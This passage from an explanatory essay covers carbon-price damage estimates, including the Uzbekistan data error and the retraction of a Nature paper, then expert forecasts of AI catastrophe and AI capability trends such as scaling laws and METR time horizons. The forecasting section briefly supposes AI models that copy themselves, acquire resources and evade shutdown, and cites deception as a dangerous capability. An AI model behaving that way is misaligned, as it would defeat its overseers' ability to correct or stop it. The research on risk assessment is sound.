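| How far goods can replace lost nature | 5% |
| Everything else | about 20% |

Three of these rows concern damages: lasting harm to growth, the damage function's parameters, and the replacement of nature. Together they account for 24 percent, more than three times the Earth system's 7 percent. That 7 percent also covers the carbon cycle and the speed of warming, so climate sensitivity alone must account for less.

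The 7 percent, though, measures how much published prices differ when researchers vary the climate part, not how uncertain the climate is. An input that few researchers vary will therefore get a small share. Climate tipping points, for instance, get 0 percent, and hardly any of the studies include them. The 24 percent for the choice of model also includes some of the climate uncertainty, since each model has its own simplified climate.

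The people who produce these prices also seem to think that damages are the weaker part. Moore's team surveyed the researchers who wrote the studies, and 48 gave complete answers. On average, they thought the literature implied a price of $60 and that the right one was $142. They attributed about $16 of the gap to the damage function and $3 to the representation of the Earth system.

Moore's headline price also depends on this survey. The team asked the authors which features make a model better, then used a machine-learning method to reweight the published estimates to match the answers. The mean was $283 a tonne, with a 5 to 95 percent range of $32 to $874. The top of that range is 27 times the bottom, compared with two or two and a half times for the best-known 90 percent ranges for climate sensitivity. When the team combined similar survey weights with a simpler regression, the mean was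 $633, so the choice of statistical method more than doubled the price even with expert opinion roughly the same.

### The Uzbekistan error

In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), published an estimate in Nature of how much warming would reduce income. They used the weather method, but split countries into regions, about 20 per country on average, and let each year's weather affect growth for up to ten years afterwards. They found that the world was already committed to losing 19 percent of its income by the middle of the century, or $38 trillion a year, whatever happened to emissions. By 2100, with high emissions, the loss would reach 62 percent, about three times what similar studies had found.

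The paper was one of the most widely reported climate studies of the year. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a forum of central banks and financial supervisors, used the new damage estimates in the scenarios it publishes for testing banks.

The authors had also posted their data and code. Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang (2025), in *Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change*, examined them and found an anomaly in the figures for Uzbekistan. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) gives the cause. The Uzbek figures for 1995 to 1999 had been converted at market exchange rates instead of at purchasing power parity, which allows for differences in local prices. The figures from 2000 came from another source, so the data showed a huge jump in the Uzbek economy between 1999 and 2000 that never took place.

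One small country could matter this much because a standard regression minimises squared errors. A point ten times as far from the line as its neighbours counts a hundred times as much, and Uzbekistan had a point for each of its regions. Il Bo Live's *Il costo del cambiamento climatico resta alto* (2025) reports that removing the Uzbek problem cut the projected loss in 2100 from 62 to 23 percent, in line with earlier work. The critics said they had not systematically checked every other country's data.

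Schötz (2025), in *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change*, found a different fault. Kotz's team had treated the regions of a country as nearly independent, but when one region has a bad year, the others usually do too. After allowing for the model's predictions, Schötz found an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country. The average of 20 readings correlated that strongly is no more precise than the average of about 1.5 independent readings, so splitting countries into regions added little information despite producing many more rows of data.

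Schötz then repeated the analysis with the original method, but grouped the data to allow for these correlations. The original paper had found that damage under high emissions would be clearly distinguishable from damage under low emissions by 2049. The correction moved that date beyond 2100. Average temperature, the most important variable in the study, no longer had a statistically significant effect. The climate variables had never explained much of the variation in growth. A model without them accounts for 25.5 percent of it, and adding all of them raises this to 29.1 percent.

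Kotz's team accepted most of the criticism. In August 2025 they released a revision with corrected Uzbek data, extra controls, and an allowance for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart. The central estimate for mid-century moved only from 19 to 17 percent, but the likely range widened from 11–29 percent to 6–31 percent. According to PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025), the yearly loss fell from $38 trillion to $32 trillion, which is still about five times the cost of limiting warming to 2 °C. Nature judged the changes too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper in December 2025. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) thanks all four outside critics by name and says that the team will submit a new version. (Schötz also works at PIK, so "outside" means outside the author team.)

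Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision still misses strong correlations between distant regions of the same economic zone. The authors reply that correlation fades with distance. Both claims could be true. In Schötz's figures, regions more than 1,000 km apart have a correlation of about zero if they are in different countries and 0.66 if they are in the same one. Most distant pairs are in different countries, so the average over all pairs will be low. For large countries such as China, Russia and the United States, a cut-off at 500 km would then leave out a lot of correlation, and the true range would be wider than 6–31 percent.

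The estimate was fragile, because a conversion error covering five years in one country had a large effect on a figure for the whole world. Peer review didn't catch the error, and central banks were using the estimate before anyone published the problem. A tax rate based on that paper alone would have had to change within two years.

But people outside the study found the fault because they could inspect its data. Nobody had to trust Kotz's judgement or Schötz's. People could disagree about what the study implied for climate policy and still agree that the Uzbek economy had not jumped in 2000. An opinion about the cost of 3 °C of warming gives critics no similar data to check.

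How far the problem extends beyond this one paper is still disputed. *Climate economics isn't broken*, a defence of the field from the EDHEC Climate Institute, a business school's research centre, cites the institute's own projections, which use different data and give losses of the same order of magnitude. Pielke (2026), an active critic in this dispute, takes the opposite view in *Cargo Cult Climate Economics*. He describes a preprint by Finbar Curtin and Matt Burgess that retested three other influential studies of this type and found that a few outliers drove the results.

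In 2018, *Uncertain impacts on economic growth when stabilizing global temperatures* had already reported 81 outlying country-years in a similar dataset, where chance would have produced about 7. The outliers were most common in the early 1990s, and the suggested causes were measurement error and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Studies that rely on these same years are not independent evidence.

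### Catastrophe and the experts

The weather method is of little use for estimating the worst outcomes, because no ice sheet collapsed in the years it studies. Yet those outcomes may account for most of the price. Economists who wanted to include them have often had to ask experts for their judgement.

In a 1994 survey, Nordhaus asked 19 experts, mostly economists but with some natural scientists, how much the world would lose on several paths of warming and how likely it was to lose a quarter or more of its income. The natural scientists gave far higher figures than the mainstream economists. When Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer revised his models around 2000, they used the survey's probabilities to value the damage from catastrophe, after doubling them to reflect growing concern about abrupt climate change. At 2.5 °C of warming, catastrophe made up about two thirds of the total damage, so most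 of the damage in a leading carbon price model depended on the judgement of 19 people and on Nordhaus and Boyer's choice to double their probabilities.

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem goes well beyond the catastrophe term. In *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon*, Pindyck (2016) called damage functions "ad hoc", with little or no basis in theory or data. He thinks we can learn almost nothing from them about the chance of a disaster, and that a complex model only hides this. He argues that the equations and parameters are already the modeller's opinion.

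His alternative is to drop the model and survey a large number of experts openly. Pindyck (2018), in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, asked how likely climate change was to reduce world GDP by various amounts in 50 years if governments did nothing new. He illustrates the method with a hypothetical expert:

| Loss of GDP | Probability | Contribution to the expected loss, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
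| 0% | 25% | 0 |
| 2% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 6% | 0.6 |
| 20% | 5% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 4% | 2.0 |

The expected loss is 5.1 percent. Losses of 20 percent or more have a combined probability of 9 percent but contribute 3 of the 5.1 points. If policy could rule them out, the expected loss would fall to about 2.3 percent.

Pindyck also asked how much emissions would have to fall to rule them out. The price is then

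average cost per tonne = present value of the losses avoided ÷ tonnes of emissions cut

With growth of 2 percent and a discount rate of 4 percent, Pindyck's 2016 formula values the improvement in this example at about 1.2 years of world GDP. If GDP is $80 trillion and achieving the improvement requires cutting emissions by a trillion tonnes, the price is about $95 a tonne. An expert who thinks half that cut would be enough would arrive at twice the price. The calculation uses no temperature records or ice-core data. Pindyck says it doesn't matter whether a respondent expects severe warming with mild effects or mild warming with severe effects, so the formula doesn't need an estimate of climate sensitivity.

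Several hundred people answered the survey. Their beliefs implied a price of $200 a tonne or more, at a time when the US government's figure was about $40. Climate scientists' answers implied around $300 or more, and economists' around $170. When Pindyck removed the outliers and kept only respondents highly confident in their answers, the price fell to between $80 and $100. The price therefore depends heavily on whose answers are counted, and confidence is not evidence of being right. Pindyck concludes that the answers vary too much to support any single price, or even a narrow range.

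Pindyck's price is an average over a large cut in emissions, whereas the usual social cost of carbon is marginal. If total damage grew with the square of total emissions, for example, the last tonne would do twice as much harm as the average tonne. Pindyck prefers the average for several reasons. A marginal price gives the correct tax today only if emissions are already on the best possible path, and it changes from year to year, which makes it awkward as a policy. The average is less sensitive to the discount rate, because he discounts the tonnes as well as the benefits. It is also the only one of the two that a survey can estimate, because no expert can say how much harm a single tonne does.

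Pindyck's method is the closest that carbon pricing comes to the AI calculations of Jones and others, because it begins with stated probabilities of a disaster. But he also asks how many tonnes of emissions must be cut to prevent the disaster, which gives him a price per tonne. That number of tonnes, however, is as much a matter of opinion as the probabilities.

### The modellers' reply

Rennert's team cite Pindyck among the critics of the older models and partly agree with those critics. They concede that the damage functions behind earlier official prices relied largely on decades-old studies. In response, they rebuilt each part of the model from recent research, attached probabilities to the uncertain inputs, and published the result as open-source software in separate modules. James Stock, a member of the team, had already weighed the merits of such models with Gilbert Metcalf in 2017.

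This is a fairly convincing answer to the charge that damage functions have no empirical basis. Somebody who thinks $84 is too much for farming can look up the crop studies, change that module and run the model again. A critic of Pindyck's approach can't do the same, because a respondent's estimate of a 20 percent chance of losing a fifth of world GDP has no separate parts to check or change.

The rebuilt model is weaker on catastrophe. It approximates a rapid collapse of Antarctic ice but includes no other tipping points, and its developers say that adding more would probably raise the price. Researchers still turn to surveys to estimate how such events would affect the economy. A report by the University of Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker, covered in Common Dreams' *Scientists Warn 'Garbage' Models Underestimate Risk of Economic Collapse From Climate Crisis* (2026), argues that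 economic models miss cascading failures because they assume the future will behave like the past. Its evidence includes the opinions of 68 climate scientists.

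## Expert and forecaster probabilities of AI catastrophe

Calculations like Jones's rely on people's stated probabilities of AI catastrophe. Most of the figures in circulation come from a few projects in which researchers asked different groups different questions, so it matters who answered and what they were predicting.

### The 2022 tournament

The most thorough attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an organisation that studies forecasting methods, held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other dangers, or superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts. They estimated the chances of human extinction and of a catastrophe. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024),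 an interview with FRI's research director, Karger defines a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 percent of the world's population within five years.

FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert in its forecasting tournament gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 6 percent chance of extinction by 2100, from all causes together. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. The two groups differed most on AI. The AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI was 3 percent, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent, and about three quarters of them gave 1 percent or less. These AI figures appear in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider the tournament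 the best-run exercise of its kind but distrust its results.

Paying people for accurate forecasts about 2100 is hard because most of them won't live long enough to collect. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) instead proposes reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. In trials on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. FRI used reciprocal scoring in the tournament and also paid bonuses for persuasive written arguments.

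Reciprocal scoring works if the best way to guess a careful colleague's answer is to work out the true one. When forecasters have little evidence, they may find it easier to look up the last published median. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the tournament's own medians can now be used this way. The range of answers in a later tournament could therefore be narrower even if nobody had learned anything about AI.

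FRI hoped that argument would bring the experts and superforecasters closer to agreement, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. They find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if people were looking for confirmation of what they already believed, on questions where nobody could prove them wrong for decades. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried the others were.

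Participants who gave high probabilities for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, so their AI figures seem to partly reflect a general sense of how fragile the world is. The selection of participants may also have affected the results. According to readers of FRI's announcement who quote the full report, 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts' 3 percent thus comes from a small group of specialists who were willing to spend months debating extinction.

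### Two larger surveys

The research group AI Impacts surveyed many more people but asked much less of each. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the group's 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Each participant received one of three similar questions about the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One concerned future AI advances in general, another concerned humans' inability to control advanced AI, and the third concerned future AI advances within the next 100 years.

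The general version of the question drew 1,321 answers, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. It has no end date, so one person who answers 5 percent might be thinking of this century and another of the next thousand years. "Disempowerment" also covers outcomes in which everybody survives. The 5 percent therefore does not confirm the tournament's 3 percent for extinction by 2100.

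*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts can revise their answers after seeing each other's anonymous answers and reasons. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. The highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

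These figures are much higher than the tournament's mainly because the threshold for catastrophe is lower. Harm counts as catastrophic if it includes, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. The tournament's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The two Delphi thresholds also differ from each other by a factor of a hundred, because a million deaths amount to $10 trillion at the $10 million per life that US agencies use. An economist who wanted to multiply the 21.5 percent by a loss would not know which loss to use.

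Adding the risks up would also be a mistake. If eighteen risks of 10 percent each were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of reading because they did not ask about the combined probability and the outcomes probably overlap.

| Source | Who answered | Outcome | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 3% |
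| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Delphi study, 2025 | Experts on the risk in question | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |

### How the question shapes the answer

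Survey estimates can depend more on who responds than on what the respondents know about AI. The organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience almost the same question that AI Impacts had asked researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5 percent before the event, about three times the researchers' mean. People who attend an event on AI risk are an extreme case of self-selection, but milder forms affect most of these surveys. The Delphi team, for instance, let experts nominate themselves and had them rate only risks within their own fields. Of the 826 people it invited through channels it could track, a fifth completed the survey.

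The format of the answer can have an even larger effect. In a separate survey of the public, FRI asked some people for the chance of human extinction as a percentage and others for odds of one in some number. The median was about 5 percent in the first format and about 1 in 15 million in the second, a difference of nearly six orders of magnitude. The two versions also showed people different examples of probabilities, which may explain some of the difference. An FRI employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller could change an estimate of 3 percent by a large factor.

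Estimates of rare events can also come out too high because errors have far more room above a true value near zero than below it. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* calls this the end-of-scale effect. Suppose that 95 percent of respondents correctly give a risk of 0.1 percent and the others carelessly answer 50 percent. The mean is then 2.6 percent, 26 times the true value. A median would avoid this problem, but it would also discard the opinion of a minority who may have good reasons for high answers. The mean in the AI Impacts survey is more than three times the median, and we cannot tell from the survey which of them belongs in an expected loss.

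### Why the two camps disagree

After the tournament, FRI brought together 22 people who disagreed even more sharply about AI. The concerned group put the risk by 2100 at about 25 percent and the sceptics at about 0.1 percent, in the round figures Karger gives to Rodriguez and Harris. FRI wanted to know whether the two groups misunderstood each other, expected different things in the next few years or in the long run, or saw the world differently.

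The participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the project, and Karger thinks that by the end they largely understood each other's arguments. Their estimates still did not converge. FRI also looked for cruxes, events before 2030 that would change people's minds. One was a finding by independent testers that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The sceptics would raise their estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent if that happened, but they gave it only a 1 percent chance. On average, then, they expected the answer to change their estimate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Learning the answer to even the best short-term question would narrow the 25-point gap by only about one point on average.

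That makes these probabilities hard to use as an anchor, since evidence should be able to rule out some values. The participants' own expectations imply that neither camp will have much reason to change its estimate by 2030, but both groups could be wrong. If the testers did make that finding, the sceptics' figure would rise tenfold.

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in at least 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90 percent chance and the concerned group 88 percent. They also gave similar answers about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which included extinction and a halving of the population with a large fall in wellbeing. The concerned group put the chance at 40 percent and the sceptics at 30 percent. Karger concludes that much of the disagreement is about timing. This is encouraging for people who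 want both groups to support long-term research, but it doesn't help much in setting a price on today's development, because the groups' estimates of the risk this century still differ by a factor of 250.

### What the settled questions show

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the tournament's short-term forecasts on the 38 questions, out of 172, that have known outcomes. Both groups had expected much slower progress in AI than occurred. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

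| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But better language models explain all four, so the results favour the experts much less strongly than that. Even the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of only 24.6 percent.

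It is tempting to conclude that their 3 percent for extinction must be too low as well. To see how far that follows, it helps to split the probability into two factors:

probability of catastrophe ≈ probability that powerful AI arrives in time × probability of catastrophe if it does

Faster progress raises the first factor, but the sceptics in FRI's follow-up already put it at 90 percent, so raising it to 100 would only take their risk from 0.1 to 0.11 percent. Almost all of their disagreement with the concerned group is about the second factor, which test scores don't measure. Faster progress could still raise the second factor, because AI that arrives early leaves less time to prepare and more of the century for things to go wrong. When FRI asked the tournament's superforecasters to assume that human-level general AI arrives by 2070, they more than quadrupled their extinction figure to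 about 1 percent, which is still a third of the experts' median.

Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so the superforecasters were not simply too pessimistic about technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risk, so nobody can yet use these results to decide whose extinction forecasts to trust.

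Individual participants did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend. A median can't correct an error that most people share, such as the low expectations for AI.

### No reference class and no theory

Narayanan and Kapoor ask how anyone could justify these probabilities to a skeptic. An insurer can justify an estimate of the probability of a car accident by pointing to a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Choosing a different sensible set of past drivers might change the estimate by 20 percent. For human extinction from AI, people have tried reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, but no past case involves developing superintelligent AI or losing control of it.

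A reliable theory could take the place of past cases, as physics partly does for asteroid impacts. The attempts they cite for AI compare the computing power of machines with a rough estimate of the human brain's. Even a good estimate would only help predict when powerful AI will arrive, not whether people could control it. They argue that a forecaster without a reference class or a theory is guessing. The tournament's written explanations largely support this. Most forecasters told plausible stories about how AI might or might not kill everyone, and few used quantitative models for that step.

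They object partly on grounds of legitimacy, holding that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their main example is restricting the release of open AI models. A tax restricts less than a ban, but a developer who has to pay it can fairly ask how the rate was set, and the median of 1,321 replies would be a poor justification.

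Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because in some circles a high estimate of doom has become a way to show commitment. These suspicions are reasonable, but nobody has measured the size of the resulting bias. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside most reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. That is a political principle, so it can't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

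On the tournament questions that have been settled, the superforecasters had no overall advantage over the specialists, and they did worse on AI. These results give little support for choosing the superforecasters' figure if only one can be used. The reason to prefer it comes from earlier research, which found that trained generalists predict better than specialists.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

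A good track record could make up for a missing explanation. People trust weather forecasters without following their calculations because the forecasts are usually accurate. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record shows almost nothing about whether someone overestimates rare events, and support this with a calculation.

Two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, both know the true probability of every event they are asked about, but G never reports anything below 1 percent. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance, F reports that probability and G reports 1 percent. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each forecast receives a logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.

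G loses points only on events with a true probability below 1 percent, which make up one event in a hundred. Even there the average loss is tiny, about 0.0025. Spread over all events, F's advantage is therefore

1% × 0.0025 = 0.000025 per forecast

Luck has a far larger effect on the scores. Their variance is about 0.1, so the average over N forecasts has a random error of about √(0.1 / N). At 100 million forecasts this error is about 0.00003, still as large as F's advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore estimate that detecting the advantage would require on the order of a hundred million forecasts. For the Brier score, which uses squared errors and so penalises G even less, they get about a trillion. They conclude that this sort of overestimation is "empirically undetectable".

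This conclusion is too strong, because the calculation assumes that F and G forecast different events. Most of the random error then comes from chance outcomes of events that G forecasts as well as F. If both forecast the same events, their scores are identical wherever their forecasts agree, so that error cancels. About 100,000 forecasts would then be enough, and only the roughly 1,000 on events less than 1 percent likely would affect the comparison. An examiner could detect a cruder error with even fewer. Suppose someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens. If 1 percent were right, that would occur only about 5 percent of the time.

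So it is mathematically possible to test forecasters' skill at rare events, but suitable events are hard to find. They would have to be unlikely, unrelated to each other and settled within a few years. They would also have to resemble AI catastrophe closely enough for success in forecasting them to carry over, as would the smaller incidents on which Abaluck proposes to check forecasters. The lack of such a reference class is therefore a more serious obstacle than the scoring rule.

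Narayanan and Kapoor also object that the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates of rare events more than overestimates. Reporting 0.01 percent when the true chance is 1 percent adds nearly four times as much to the average penalty as reporting 1 percent when the true chance is 0.01 percent. The penalty is infinite if a forecaster reports zero and the event happens. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that an unsure forecaster will report a probability towards the top of the range they consider plausible.

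Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 1 percent gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5 percent. That figure is also the right one for a price based on expected loss, because an expected loss is itself an average. This holds even though 0.5 percent looks high next to 0.1 percent, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale.

### Can governments do without the numbers?

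Karger defends forecasting by arguing that policymakers already rely on forecasts, usually without stating them. A politician who holds a hearing on AI risk must think the risk is large enough to matter. Writing the forecast down as a number lets others see where they disagree. He compares such forecasts to the surveys of expected inflation and growth that central banks have followed since the 1960s.

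He is right that a government can't avoid the question by refusing to pick a number. If it charges developers nothing for catastrophe risk, it treats the harm they add as zero, or as too small to be worth charging for. But forecasts of AI catastrophe lack the track record of inflation forecasts, which economists can check within a year or so and have been checking for six decades. Karger concedes that there is less evidence that subjective forecasts are useful, and that a policymaker will struggle to rely on a "black box number" from strangers recruited online.

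*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) found that rounding 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to match common verbal expressions made them less accurate, which is good evidence that numbers carry more information than vague words. But those forecasts could be checked against what happened, so the result cannot show that the difference between 0.4 and 3 percent for AI extinction is also informative. People also react very differently to the same number. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent.

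A more promising reply is that even a very wide range can rule out some policies. Suppose a safety measure would cost $1,000 per person and remove a tenth of the risk. With a life valued at $10 million, and leaving aside how far off the danger is, the measure pays for itself if the risk is above

$1,000 ÷ (0.1 × $10 million) = 0.1%

Most of the tournament's AI experts and most of its superforecasters put the risk of extinction above that threshold, so they could support the measure despite their disagreements. If the measure cost $50,000 per person, the risk would have to exceed 5 percent to justify it. That figure lies inside the experts' middle range of 0.25 to 12 percent, so the forecasts would not show whether the measure was worthwhile. A wide range is good enough for cheap measures with large effects, but it is much less useful for setting a tax rate, because someone has to choose a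 figure within the range.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept something close to this. They want governments to choose policies that fit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay answers that the risk could also be high, and that the policies should do some good in that case too. This seems right, because a government that tests its plans only against the low estimates has in effect chosen those estimates.

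The example above also assumes that the measure removes a tenth of the risk, and an overall probability of catastrophe is no evidence for that. Another reader of the essay raises the same problem. A forecast of AI risk depends on what people do about it, and companies work on making their AI controllable anyway because customers want products that follow instructions, so there is no obvious baseline without mitigation. The reader concludes that probabilities are entirely useless here, which is too strong, since researchers can specify two scenarios and ask for the probability of catastrophe in each.

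Saeri and colleagues had experts consider both a scenario with no new safeguards and one in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce AI risks. The experts' probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 percent in the first scenario to 12 percent in the second, and from 16.6 to 7 percent for harm from competition between AI developers.

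A difference in probability between two scenarios is closer to a response coefficient than any single probability is. But the researchers deliberately kept the description of the safeguards short, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. The experts also compared two sets of policies, not two amounts of AI development, so the drop of nearly ten percentage points does not measure how much risk one more training run adds.

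## Measured trends in AI capability as a candidate anchor

Researchers measure how much another training run adds to an AI model's abilities, but nobody has measured how much it adds to risk. A damage price would need the first measurement as an early step in estimating harm, since the harm a model could cause presumably depends on its abilities. Researchers mostly track how well a model predicts text, the length of the tasks it can finish, and its combined score on many tests.

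### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Its prediction error is called the loss. For a single token the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the overall figure is the average. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls as a power of training compute, if the developer chooses a suitable model size:

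loss ≈ (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05

Here C is the compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A model with a loss of 2.0 typically gives the right token a probability of about 14 percent. With ten times the compute, its loss would be 1.78 and the probability 17 percent, rising to 20 percent with a hundred times the compute.

Regularities of this kind are called scaling laws. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the law by separating the model's size N from the amount of training text D:

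loss = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

The constant E is a floor, because no model can predict language perfectly. Hoffmann's group concluded that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. The group trained a smaller model, Chinchilla, which outperformed a model four times its size that had used the same compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) still treats this formula as the basic model of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text.

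Scaling laws are probably the most precise regularity in AI, but they predict a model's loss, which doesn't measure danger. Loss is the model's prediction error averaged over all kinds of text, so the same fall could come from better punctuation or better chemistry. Developers also change a model a great deal after pretraining, teaching it to follow instructions, refuse some requests and, through reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), work through long tasks. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ in what they are able to do and in whether they will help a criminal do it. Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished.

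### Time horizons

A more practical measure comes from METR (short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model it then fits a logistic curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve can be written as

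probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls off. When t equals h, the probability is 50 percent. If h is 60 minutes and b is 1, for example, the model succeeds at 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of 4-hour tasks. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, and the AI may finish them much faster.

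In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates, called Time Horizon 1.1, after enlarging its suite from 170 tasks to 228.

| Model | Old suite, minutes | New suite, minutes | Range on new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

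When METR re-estimated time horizons using new tasks and new testing software, GPT-4's estimated time horizon fell by 57 percent and GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, although neither model had changed. METR attributes the differences mainly to the new tasks and random noise, and a little to the new software.

The general direction is clear enough. If horizons had doubled only every two years after GPT-4, the best model of late 2025 would have managed tasks of about 7 minutes, and the bottom of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 is 170. How fast the trend will carry on is much less clear, because the answer depends on where one starts the line. METR fitted it over three periods, and each doubling time implies

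growth over two years = 2^(730 ÷ doubling time in days)

| Start of the fitted period | Doubling time | Growth over two years | Horizon after two years, starting from 320 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 13 times | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 48 times | 255 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | about 300 times | 1,600 hours |

Assuming a 40-hour work week, the first row ends at tasks that take less than two weeks and the last at tasks that take about 40 weeks. All three lines come from the same January table, except that METR had to use its older estimates for models before 2023. The choice among the lines depends on why progress sped up around 2024 and whether the cause will last, neither of which can be determined from a fitted line.

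The forecast also depends on the choice of tasks. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which gives about 100-fold growth over two years. Switching to the new suite therefore tripled the forecast. METR says the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which is reasonable, but nobody has a principled way to decide which distribution is correct.

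In March 2026 METR also corrected its statistical modelling, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. This correction is small relative to the trend, since with a doubling time of 89 days, horizons grow enough to offset a 20 percent reduction in about four weeks.

### The ceiling of the tests

A larger problem is that METR can estimate a model's horizon only if the model fails some tasks, and the best models failed too few. The January suite had 31 tasks that would take a person 8 hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated how long the other 26 would take.

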